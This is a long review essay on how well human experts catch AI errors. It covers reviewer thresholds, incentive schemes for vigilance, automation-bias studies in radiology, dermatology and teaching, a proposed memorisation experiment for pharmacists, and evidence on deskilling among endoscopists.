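Part of the explanation is that doubting less makes sense when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, and regards a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for flagging an answer then rises as errors become rarer. Compared with the best threshold when half of the answers are wrong, it moves up by

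ln(correct answers ÷ wrong answers) ÷ d′

standard deviations. For the reviewer in the earlier example, whose d′ was 1.53, the results are:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 22% |
| 5% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1% | about 0.01% |

The reviewer knows as much in the last row as in the first. Few reviewers would do this calculation, and it assumes that a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, which is wrong for medicine because an overdose is far worse than an unnecessary search. If the reviewer considered a missed error 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for a 5% error rate would go back to where it was at 50%. But people who have read hundreds of correct leaflets in a row may drift towards the stricter threshold without deciding to. They may also read less carefully, which lowers d′.

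Experiments with frequent errors therefore probably overestimate how well people check in ordinary work. Half the cases in one group of the Pakistani trial contained wrong advice, and Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 AI scores. The pathologists did well with an error rate of 2.3%, but they knew they were in a trial.

### What vigilance costs

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as AI improves, an effect they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their reasoning. Checking takes effort, and when the AI is almost always right, a reviewer who approves everything will almost always be right too.

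Suppose a pharmacist needs €1 to make up for the effort of checking a leaflet properly, and a proper check always finds any error. The employer can't see how carefully the pharmacist reads and pays only for leaflets that turn out to be correct. If one leaflet in 20 contains an error, checking raises the pharmacist's chance of being paid by five percentage points, so the employer has to offer €20 per correct leaflet to make checking worthwhile. With one error in 100 leaflets, the payment has to be €100, and with one in 1,000, it has to be €1,000.

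Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this problem arises under any scheme that bases pay only on how often the final output is correct, not just this simple one. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for a high overall score, may make the cost rise more slowly, but it still has to rise without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

According to Wharton's summary, an organisation might reasonably respond by giving up human review, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The organisation would do better with an AI that fails predictably, because reviewers could then concentrate on the tasks it does badly.

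Yin and colleagues propose rewarding people for finding planted errors. If the employer plants an error in one leaflet out of 20 and pays the pharmacist €20 for each one found, a proper check earns €1 on average however good the AI is, and the bonuses cost the employer only about €1 per leaflet. The proof also doesn't cover a bounty on real errors, since that depends on more than the accuracy of the final leaflet. But if only one leaflet in 1,000 has an error, the bounty would have to be €1,000 to earn the pharmacist the same average, and the pharmacist would very rarely receive it.

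The argument assumes that reviewers only weigh pay against effort. Pharmacists also care about their patients and can lose their licence, though according to Wharton's summary, professional norms are not enough when AI rarely fails. More importantly here, the model of Yin and colleagues also assumes that someone who tries hard enough will catch every error. A reviewer who does not know the dose limit could study "5 g" at length without seeing anything wrong with it, so effort would help only if it included looking the limit up.

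### What knowledge still adds

Expertise did reduce the Moses illusion, which supports the case for knowledge. Studies of knowledge neglect test people on errors they know enough to catch, so the results cannot show how those people would do without the knowledge. Someone who has never heard of Noah cannot notice that Moses is the wrong man.

Knowledge and attention work together, and the one in shorter supply limits the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer knows enough to expose 80% of the errors in a set of documents but uses that knowledge only half the time, and so catches 40%. Learning all the missing facts would raise the catch rate to 50%, while perfect attention would raise it to 80%. A reviewer from another field who could expose only 10% of the errors, and is equally inattentive, catches 5%. Perfect attention would raise that to 10%, but learning the facts would raise it to 50%. (This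 leaves out errors that people find by looking things up.)

The view that attention matters more is therefore most plausible for people who review work in their own field. Even for them, knowledge and attention are not fully separate. The graduate students in Cantor and Marsh's study were more likely to notice errors in the field they knew best, perhaps because they knew more of the facts, but perhaps also because well-practised facts come to mind more easily. If ease of recall is part of the reason, rehearsing facts would help reviewers use what they already know.

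### Warnings, prompts and rewards

General warnings have often failed to prevent mistakes. Erickson and Mattson warned people about faulty questions, and the Pakistani doctors had taken a course on judging AI output, yet both groups made many mistakes. Warnings can also make people too distrustful. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies find that people override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most. A warning that only made reviewers more suspicious would add false alarms without raising d′.

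Prompts about a particular claim seem to work better. When Erickson and Mattson replaced the question with a statement that began with Moses, and asked whether it was true or false, people missed the error 26.5% of the time instead of 52%. Ye and colleagues conclude that having people judge whether a statement is true when they first encounter it may reduce the later effect of repetition. Software could show the leaflet's "maximum 5 g a day" on its own and ask the pharmacist to confirm or reject it. But the graduate students missed errors that were bold and underlined, which suggests that pointing to a claim will not expose every mistake in it.

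Rewards alone have achieved little. Money, for example, had only a small effect on the Moses illusion. Planting errors might achieve more, because it would make errors more common and give reviewers a reason to look for them. Yin and colleagues point out that planted errors have to resemble the AI's natural ones, and suggest reusing mistakes people have already corrected. Before releasing a document, an organisation would also have to remove every planted error that reviewers missed.

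### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Raters in Dong and colleagues' experiment did this, and planted scores rarely misled them, but they also moved towards a correct AI score only 16% of the time. Every rater worked in this order, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done if they had seen the AI's scores first.

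Some evidence suggests that it matters when reviewers see the AI's suggestion. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but they were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that appeared early and with little help interpreting them. In another trial from 2026, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved on conventional resources. That comparison was of overall performance, which can hide a difference in how often people correct the AI's mistakes, as it did for the committees Shi and colleagues studied.

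Judging first also uses up much of the time that AI is supposed to save. A radiologist can read a scan before seeing the AI's opinion, but a pharmacist who first wrote a complete leaflet would hardly need the AI's. It would be quicker to write down only the most important figures, such as the maximum dose, before opening the draft. The pharmacist would then have a number to compare with "5 g", but would have to remember that number or look it up.

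## Whether experts catch more AI errors than non-experts

The four views agree that a pharmacist reviewing the paracetamol leaflet would probably be more likely than a lawyer to question "5 g". They disagree about why, so they predict different results when researchers show the same AI errors to people who know different amounts about the subject.

If reviewers need memorized facts, those who score highest on a test of them should catch the most errors, with the largest advantage on details that are only slightly wrong. If reviewers rely mainly on trained recognition, a consultant should catch more errors than a recent graduate who remembers more of the textbook. If references and procedures can replace memory, non-experts who have both should catch almost as many errors as experts. And if error detection depends mostly on attention and how much reviewers defer to the AI, experts should miss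 many errors that they know enough to correct.

Experts scored much higher on GPQA than non-experts with web access, which suggests that searching alone is not enough for hard questions, though nobody in that comparison was reviewing an AI's answer.

### Knowing the answer and keeping it

A useful comparison of experts and non-experts needs three numbers for each group: how often its members are right without AI, how often they catch the AI's errors, and how often they reject correct output. In most of the relevant studies, people see an AI's diagnosis and then give their own. They catch an error if they give the right diagnosis when the AI's is wrong, and they reject correct output if they give a different diagnosis when the AI's is right.

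To be right despite wrong advice, a person normally has to know the answer and hold on to it. Wrong advice rarely helps anyone find the right answer, so approximately:

share right despite wrong advice = share right without AI × share of those right answers kept

How often reviewers are right without AI depends on their knowledge, while how often they keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it depends on their confidence and how readily they defer to the AI. If a study reports only the product of these two rates, readers can't tell whether experts know more or defer less.

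### Mammograms and chest X-rays

The best-known comparison is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The screen also showed a category that supposedly came from an AI. This category was right for the first ten images, which established trust in the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The most experienced group had been in the job for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

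In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with advice that was wrong in two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI. This label made no difference to the doctors' diagnostic accuracy.

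| Group | Right despite wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced (11 readers) | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 25% | 19% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced (5) | 46% | 18% | 0.8 |
| Gaube and colleagues: internal and emergency medicine (127) | 38% | 25% | 0.4 |
| Radiologists (138) | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |

The percentages for Gaube and colleagues are calculated from the shares of doctors who got neither or both of their wrong-advice cases right, and from the reported gap between cases with right and wrong advice, assuming that gap is in percentage points. The d′ values are minimums because some people will have rejected wrong advice and then given a different wrong answer.

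In both studies, the experts caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms, so they were not simply more suspicious. But when the advice was wrong, even the experts were right only about half the time. In the mammogram study, the figure for the most experienced readers comes from 60 ratings by five people. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool they use at work.

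Neither study measured how people would have done without advice, so it is unclear whether the experts did better because they knew more or because they deferred less. Suppose the very experienced mammogram readers would have rated 80% of the 12 images correctly on their own, which means they kept 57% of their right answers after seeing the advice. The inexperienced readers' observed 20% could then have two explanations. They might also have been right 80% of the time alone but kept only a quarter of their right answers, which would mean they deferred more. Or they might have been right only 35% of the time alone and kept 57% of their right answers, which would mean they knew less but deferred no more than the very experienced readers.

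Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall. Each doctor saw two cases with wrong advice, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got both wrong. Nothing the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted which doctors would do so, but with only two such cases per doctor, the study could easily have missed a real connection. The radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI but followed it just as often, so sceptical opinions about AI are a poor guide to how carefully someone checks it.

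Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases. To diagnose them correctly, doctors had to know that radiologists often miss abnormalities behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Someone could memorise this, but it is about where to look rather than what a disease looks like.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians. The experiment had fewer participants than planned, so it may have missed small differences between the groups. The radiologists were already accurate on most cases, so good advice could not help them much.

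### Skin lesions

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested how accurately people sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first without AI support and then with it. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. When the AI showed its probability for every diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The least experienced participants gained the most and changed 26% of their diagnoses, compared with 15% for the experts.

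The researchers then switched the AI's probabilities wherever it favoured the correct diagnosis, so that it favoured a random wrong one instead. Compared with working alone, the median participant had gained 9.5 points with the normal AI but lost 6.3 points with the faulty one. People at every level of experience did worse with the faulty AI than without help, although only 14 had more than ten years' experience.

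This kind of loss is easier to interpret than raw accuracy because it is measured against what each person could do alone. But it still depends on knowledge, since someone who would get 40% right alone has fewer right answers to give up than someone who would get 80% right. If both had the same loss, the weaker person would have deferred more to the AI.

When the normal AI disagreed with an expert's first diagnosis, experts changed their diagnosis 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% of the time if they were not. Confident experts were usually right. The least experienced people tended to change their diagnosis even when they were confident. However, Tschandl and colleagues measured confidence by how quickly people answered, and a quick answer could also mean that the image was easy.

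### Equal skill, unequal resistance

A small study of brain scans suggests that experience can help people avoid being misled by an AI's false findings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 scans. They read each scan with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Without the AI, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers did about equally well on the scans with these false findings, rating 63%, 60% and 63% of them unremarkable. When the AI's false findings were shown, the share fell to 23% for inexperienced readers and 47% for moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

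By the earlier formula, the groups differed in how many answers they kept but barely in how many they got right alone. Deference may therefore explain the gap better than knowledge does, although the most experienced readers may have known something that the unaided ratings did not measure. One false finding was an infundibulum, a normal widening where an artery branches off. A reader who recognises it can explain what the AI marked, whereas a beginner may only have a general impression that the scan looks fine. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so one unusual reader could have changed a group's result considerably.

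Experts might also resist wrong advice because they resist advice of any kind. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts in an art task with professionals in a dermatology task. Working alone, both groups were right 51% of the time on the items for which they later received misleading advice. With that advice, the non-experts' accuracy fell to 34% and the professionals' to 44%.

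When the AI was wrong, the professionals kept 85% of their right answers, compared with 67% for the non-experts. But when the professionals were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its advice only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The professionals were less likely to change their answers, but no better at judging when they should. They gave up right answers for bad advice (15%) at least as often as they gave up wrong answers for good advice (10%). The two groups did different tasks, so the difference between them may not come from expertise.

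Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Their performance did improve when they received extra information that the AI lacked. An organisation that chose reviewers by how often they overrule an AI might select people who are stubborn rather than good at spotting its errors.

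### Separating ignorance from deference

In the trial reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before seeing a language model's answers. The paper's figures imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician had first given the right answer in 48 of those 92 and a wrong answer in the other 44.

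The physicians kept 31 of their 48 right answers and gave up 17. None of their 44 wrong answers became right, so 44 of the 61 wrong final answers had been wrong from the start. Missing knowledge seems to have caused more than twice as many failures as deference did.

This is better evidence that knowledge matters than a comparison of job titles, because it records whether each physician could answer each question. The questions came largely from medical exams, so they tested textbook knowledge as well as reasoning. However, a wrong first answer can also come from carelessness. Some of the 44 physicians may also have rejected the model's wrong answer but kept a wrong answer of their own, which would count as a catch if they had only been asked to flag errors.

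Each physician in the trial had also just chosen an answer, so any disagreement with the model was obvious. A pharmacist reading a finished leaflet has no such answer to compare it with, so lapses of attention like the Moses illusion are probably more common in ordinary review than they were in the trial.

Some of the deference was also reasonable. The model was right 87.5% of the time, while physicians using it were right 82.6% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its every answer. Someone who is barely sure of an answer has good reason to defer to such a model. Firmer knowledge might therefore make people defer less, in addition to filling gaps in what they know.

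Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested 28 physicians at four levels, from those who had just finished residency to consultants in blood diseases. Each diagnosed five cases alone, then with ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and then with the model's reasoning as well. Working alone, the specialists did better than the others, but the suggestions narrowed the gap until the differences were no longer statistically significant. With seven physicians at each level, the groups may still have differed, but the result shows how an assisted test could hide a lack of knowledge that would matter when the AI was wrong.

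Physicians rarely improved when the suggestions left out the correct diagnosis, even when they saw the model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues call such suggestions misleading, but a list without the right diagnosis would not help anyone, whether or not it misled them. The researchers did not report how often each group resisted the wrong suggestions.

Beginners can miss AI errors even when they have references. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, found that most learners on an online science and technology course struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors, although they had reading materials and the internet. Stevens News reports that learners who met these errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some learners relied on prior knowledge to decide which answers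 to verify, which works poorly for someone new to a subject. The result suggests that access to references is not enough, but it doesn't count against checking procedures, because a rule to verify every answer would have removed that choice.

Medical training may not help with some errors. According to DHInsights, Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country and her colleagues found that doctors misjudged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had misclassified. They made the same mistake when patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment. The doctors did about as badly as non-professionals had in an earlier study. To find the error, they had to compare recovery rates, and remembering more medical facts would probably not have helped.

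### Teachers and an obviously wrong grade

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would correct a plainly wrong grade. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. The fair score was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the score, and the others that an AI had.

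In the harsh version, teachers' own grades were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair score when they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points away when they thought an AI had. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points off, so teachers corrected roughly half of the error in both cases. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap from the fair score by 0.30 points, or about 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no clear difference.

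Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper itself supports a weaker conclusion. The AI label added 0.46 points for teachers younger than 51 and 0.44 for those with a master's or doctoral degree, and had little effect on older teachers and those with only a bachelor's degree. These figures compare AI scores with colleagues' scores within each group, so they don't show that highly qualified teachers graded less fairly than others. The same pattern would appear if highly qualified teachers were especially good at correcting colleagues. Some differences between groups, including the one by age, are also uncertain. The effect of the label did not vary significantly with years of teaching.

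None of these measures of expertise covered subject knowledge, and the teachers didn't need it, because they could work out from the list alone that four correct answers out of five make 8 out of 10. The experiment is good evidence that professionals leave errors uncorrected even when they have the correct answer, but it cannot show whether a teacher with a master's degree in history would miss more mistakes in an AI-written history lesson.

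All the proposed scores were wrong, so the study did not measure false alarms. It also had no version without a proposed score. Some teachers may have disagreed that 8 was fair, since several said they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when they grade.

### What else comes with experience

Comparing senior with junior staff cannot show which difference between them helps people catch errors, because several differences tend to grow together with experience. A radiologist with 15 years of experience has seen more scans than a trainee and probably knows more about the diseases, but may also be more confident, have better checking habits, and be more used to overruling others. People who were bad at the work may also have left before becoming senior.

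Someone who passed a specialist exam last month may recall more of the textbook than a more experienced colleague who passed it twenty years ago. Testing both on the same AI errors would help show whether catching errors depends more on memorized facts or on recognition gained through experience. But the comparisons of radiologists, skin-lesion readers and blood specialists grouped people by specialty, rank or years of experience, not by their scores on a test of facts.

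Confidence is also easy to confuse with expertise. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses "experts" to mean people who consider themselves knowledgeable, with or without professional training. These people may reject more advice without being any better at judging it. The paper cites research in which experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

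Attitudes and effort also affect how many AI errors people catch. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help, and they corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took more work or when they had a favourable view of AI. If senior staff have a less favourable view of AI, they will catch more of its errors for a reason unrelated to their knowledge.

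*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes a measure in which researchers record each person's answer before showing the AI's, then count how often people switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. This controls for whether people had the right answer to begin with, but not for how sure they were of it or how they came to know it.

Learning a single fact can sometimes make up for some lack of experience. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their AI relied on the skin around one type of lesion, where sun damage is a clue that people frequently miss. When they taught medical students to look for it, correct diagnoses of that lesion rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. A comparison by years of experience would not have shown that the students lacked a fact that was easy to teach.

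### The missing experiment

Researchers could separate recall from everything that usually comes with it by choosing at random which facts each reviewer learns by heart. Such an experiment might work as follows:

1. Recruit 200 pharmacists with similar training, and choose 200 rarely used drugs whose dose limits few of them remember.
2. Teach everyone what each drug does and how its dose compares with those of related drugs, so that they all have similar structural knowledge.
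3. For each pharmacist, pick half of the drugs at random. The pharmacist memorises the exact limits for those drugs and spends the same amount of time on other facts about the rest.
4. A week later, give everyone the same reference database and an AI-written leaflet for each drug. Twenty leaflets state a wrong limit, ten of them for drugs whose limits the pharmacist memorised.
5. Test recall of all the limits after the review, so that the test doesn't reveal what to look for.

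Each reviewer would check both sets of drugs, so differences between reviewers in experience, general confidence and attitudes to AI could not explain a difference in results between the sets. The experiment would yield 2,000 judgements of wrong limits for each set, enough to measure a difference in catch rates to within three or four percentage points. The other 180 leaflets would give the false-alarm rates.

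If reviewers need to have facts memorised, the pharmacists should catch clearly more errors in the dose limits they had memorised, even though they could look up the others in a minute. If inattention is the main problem, they should miss many errors in the memorised limits and then give the correct limits on the recall test. A second group could follow a rule to look up every dose. If procedures can replace memory, the advantage of memorising should almost disappear in that group.

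Memorising a limit also makes it look familiar, so the design would need a third group to separate recall from recognition. These pharmacists would read the correct limits as often as the first group rehearsed them, but would never have to recall them from memory. If they caught as many errors as the first group despite doing worse on the recall test, recognition would be enough to catch this kind of error.

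The planted errors should vary in size and kind. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) separates errors that readers can detect from the surrounding text from those that also require knowledge of the world. Memorised dose limits should help most when the wrong number is close to the right one, and should not help reviewers notice that a leaflet contradicts itself about storage. If pharmacists still caught more of these contradictions in leaflets on drugs whose limits they had memorised, they were probably reading those leaflets more closely, and recall alone would not explain the dosing errors they caught.

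Limits memorised last week may not help reviewers in the same way as knowledge gained over twenty years of practice. To study this, researchers could test several hundred working pharmacists separately on exact limits, sense of scale and recognising faulty leaflets, then compare people who differ on only one of the three. The sample would need to be large because pharmacists who are good at one of these are usually good at the others.

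## Whether experienced practitioners lose checking ability when AI does the work

Most of today's expert reviewers learned their field by doing the work themselves, and many of them now do less of it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the danger of losing practice in industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers had automated the routine work and kept a human operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed. Operators who only watch get no practice at the task they may have to take over, and they need more skill than usual when they do, because something has already gone wrong.

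Bainbridge gave two reasons why knowledge would fade along with manual skill. People retrieve facts efficiently only if they use them often, and they develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge thought that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. At one plant, operators kept in practice by switching the process back to manual at night, unless managers were there to stop them.

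An operator monitoring a system also has to know what correct behaviour looks like. Bainbridge noted that companies had operators log readings to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

This argument had few measurements to support it. Later research has tested parts of it, mostly by studying either factual knowledge or skills.

### Facts left to the computer

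In *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to keep the statements recalled fewer than those who expected it to erase them, but were good at remembering where to find them. *The Psychologist* pointed out that the experiments did not involve the internet and that writing the statements in a notebook might have had the same effect.

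The paper also claimed that hard questions make people think of computers. After trying to answer hard trivia questions, people took longer to name the colour of printed words such as "Google", as if the words had caught their attention. The Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, failed to reproduce this effect in 2018. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) also reports a failure to reproduce it.

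Because of such failures, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite the 2011 paper only for its historical role. That seems too strict, because the best-known failures concern the colour-naming experiment, while the finding about saved statements matters more to reviewers. *Internet use, users, and cognition* (2023) replicated that finding. People recalled more of the statements they believed erased than those they believed saved, whether or not they had been told to memorise them. But they did not remember the storage folders significantly better than the statements themselves.

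One explanation is that people stop making an effort to learn information they have stored elsewhere, much as they do with information they have been told to forget. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (2025) describes this parallel. A pharmacist who reads about a new drug, knowing the database will always have its dose limit, will probably remember the limit less well than a colleague without a database.

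The experiments provide much less evidence about facts that people already know well. Participants encountered each statement once and took a memory test soon afterwards, whereas an experienced pharmacist has used the paracetamol limit for years. The researchers also did not test whether people would notice a mistake, which might require only recognition.

Offloading can also free memory for other things. In an experiment by Storm and Stone, which *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* summarises, a list of words interfered less with learning the next list when people could save the first one on a computer. A pharmacist who does not have to keep six dose limits in mind might likewise be better at following how six drugs interact. But *Digital amnesia* (2026), a study of screenshots, notes that such benefits may be brief, and the earlier experiments mostly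 used short word lists.

The benefit of offloading is clearer when people need to remember to do something. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), external reminders can reduce memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. This supports the checking procedures described earlier, because knowing where to look up a dose doesn't help a reviewer who forgets to check it.

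### Which skills fade first

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. Within a day of training, they had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, their average performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, which put the typical person below about 92% of people who had just finished training. Skills built over twenty years of work probably last longer than skills learned in a training course, so experienced reviewers may lose less.

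People retained physical skills better than cognitive ones, and they retained skill at tasks requiring speed better than at tasks requiring accuracy. Checking an AI's work is a cognitive task that requires accuracy, so it is among the skills that fade faster. But the losses were smaller when researchers tested recognition rather than recall, which is encouraging for reviewers because they see the AI's answer and do not have to produce it.

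Aviation shows a similar split. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

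Recognising a failed instrument is the closest of these to detecting an AI's mistake. A pilot has to notice that a reading doesn't fit the others, just as a reviewer has to notice that a claim doesn't fit what they know. The pilots could still scan their instruments well, but looking in the right places did not guarantee that they would notice a fault.

Margondai and colleagues take the study as evidence that automation degrades these thinking skills. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one stage of their career, so the pilots may never have been much better. Pilots whose minds wandered less while the automation was flying tended to do better. This suggests that supervising a machine attentively might preserve some of the skill, though pilots who were better at the thinking may have found it easier to stay engaged.

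In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes a group of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, but the accountants had to do the work themselves, which may be harder than judging whether a finished account is right.

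### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known study of skill loss among AI users comes from Poland and concerns colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like an adenoma. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

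*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system in late 2021. Once introduced, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still worked without it on some days. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

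The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They did 1,443 examinations without AI, 795 before its introduction and 648 after. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

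The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved, but the five female endoscopists accounted for about two-thirds of the total fall. Their rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%. The centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

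With the AI switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations. This rate was higher than on the days without AI, but lower than before anyone had used it. The AI may have made up for only part of a decline in the doctors' performance. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time to look for them.

### Objections to the Polish study

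Patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% of them were men, up from 38%. Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so the age difference would lower the detection rate and the sex difference would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. But Zhou (2025) cautions in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for gastroenterologists, that other differences probably remain. For example, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

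Zhou also points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. Doctors who hurry will find fewer adenomas even if their skill has not changed. The doctors had reason to hurry, because the centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to work through their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this workload alone could have lowered the detection rate.

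Margondai and colleagues consider two of the study's other measures hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 and 0.063).

The objection is weak for the total number of adenomas. The drop from 0.54 to 0.43 is about 20%, almost the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate. It was not statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies widely from patient to patient. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, since a doctor who had become worse at seeing growths should have missed some of these too. But advanced adenomas were rare, and the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half. The doctors may also have missed mainly small growths, which are easier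 to overlook.

The researchers have been more careful in print than in some of their public statements. When the study came out, Romańczyk called the results "concerning", according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The paper says that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection and calls for randomised crossover trials. In a later reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori wrote that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that better studies would have to determine whether the effect is real. Mori told Lenharo in 2026 that the finding needed confirmation, but that people who use AI should be aware of the risk to their skills.

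### Follow-ups in Norway and Japan

Mori is also an author of the most important follow-up, which did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies behind them, and six had done more than 1,000. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and some polyps are adenomas.)

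| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for patient differences where these mattered, the researchers found that neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Three of the experienced doctors had higher rates at the end, and three had lower rates.

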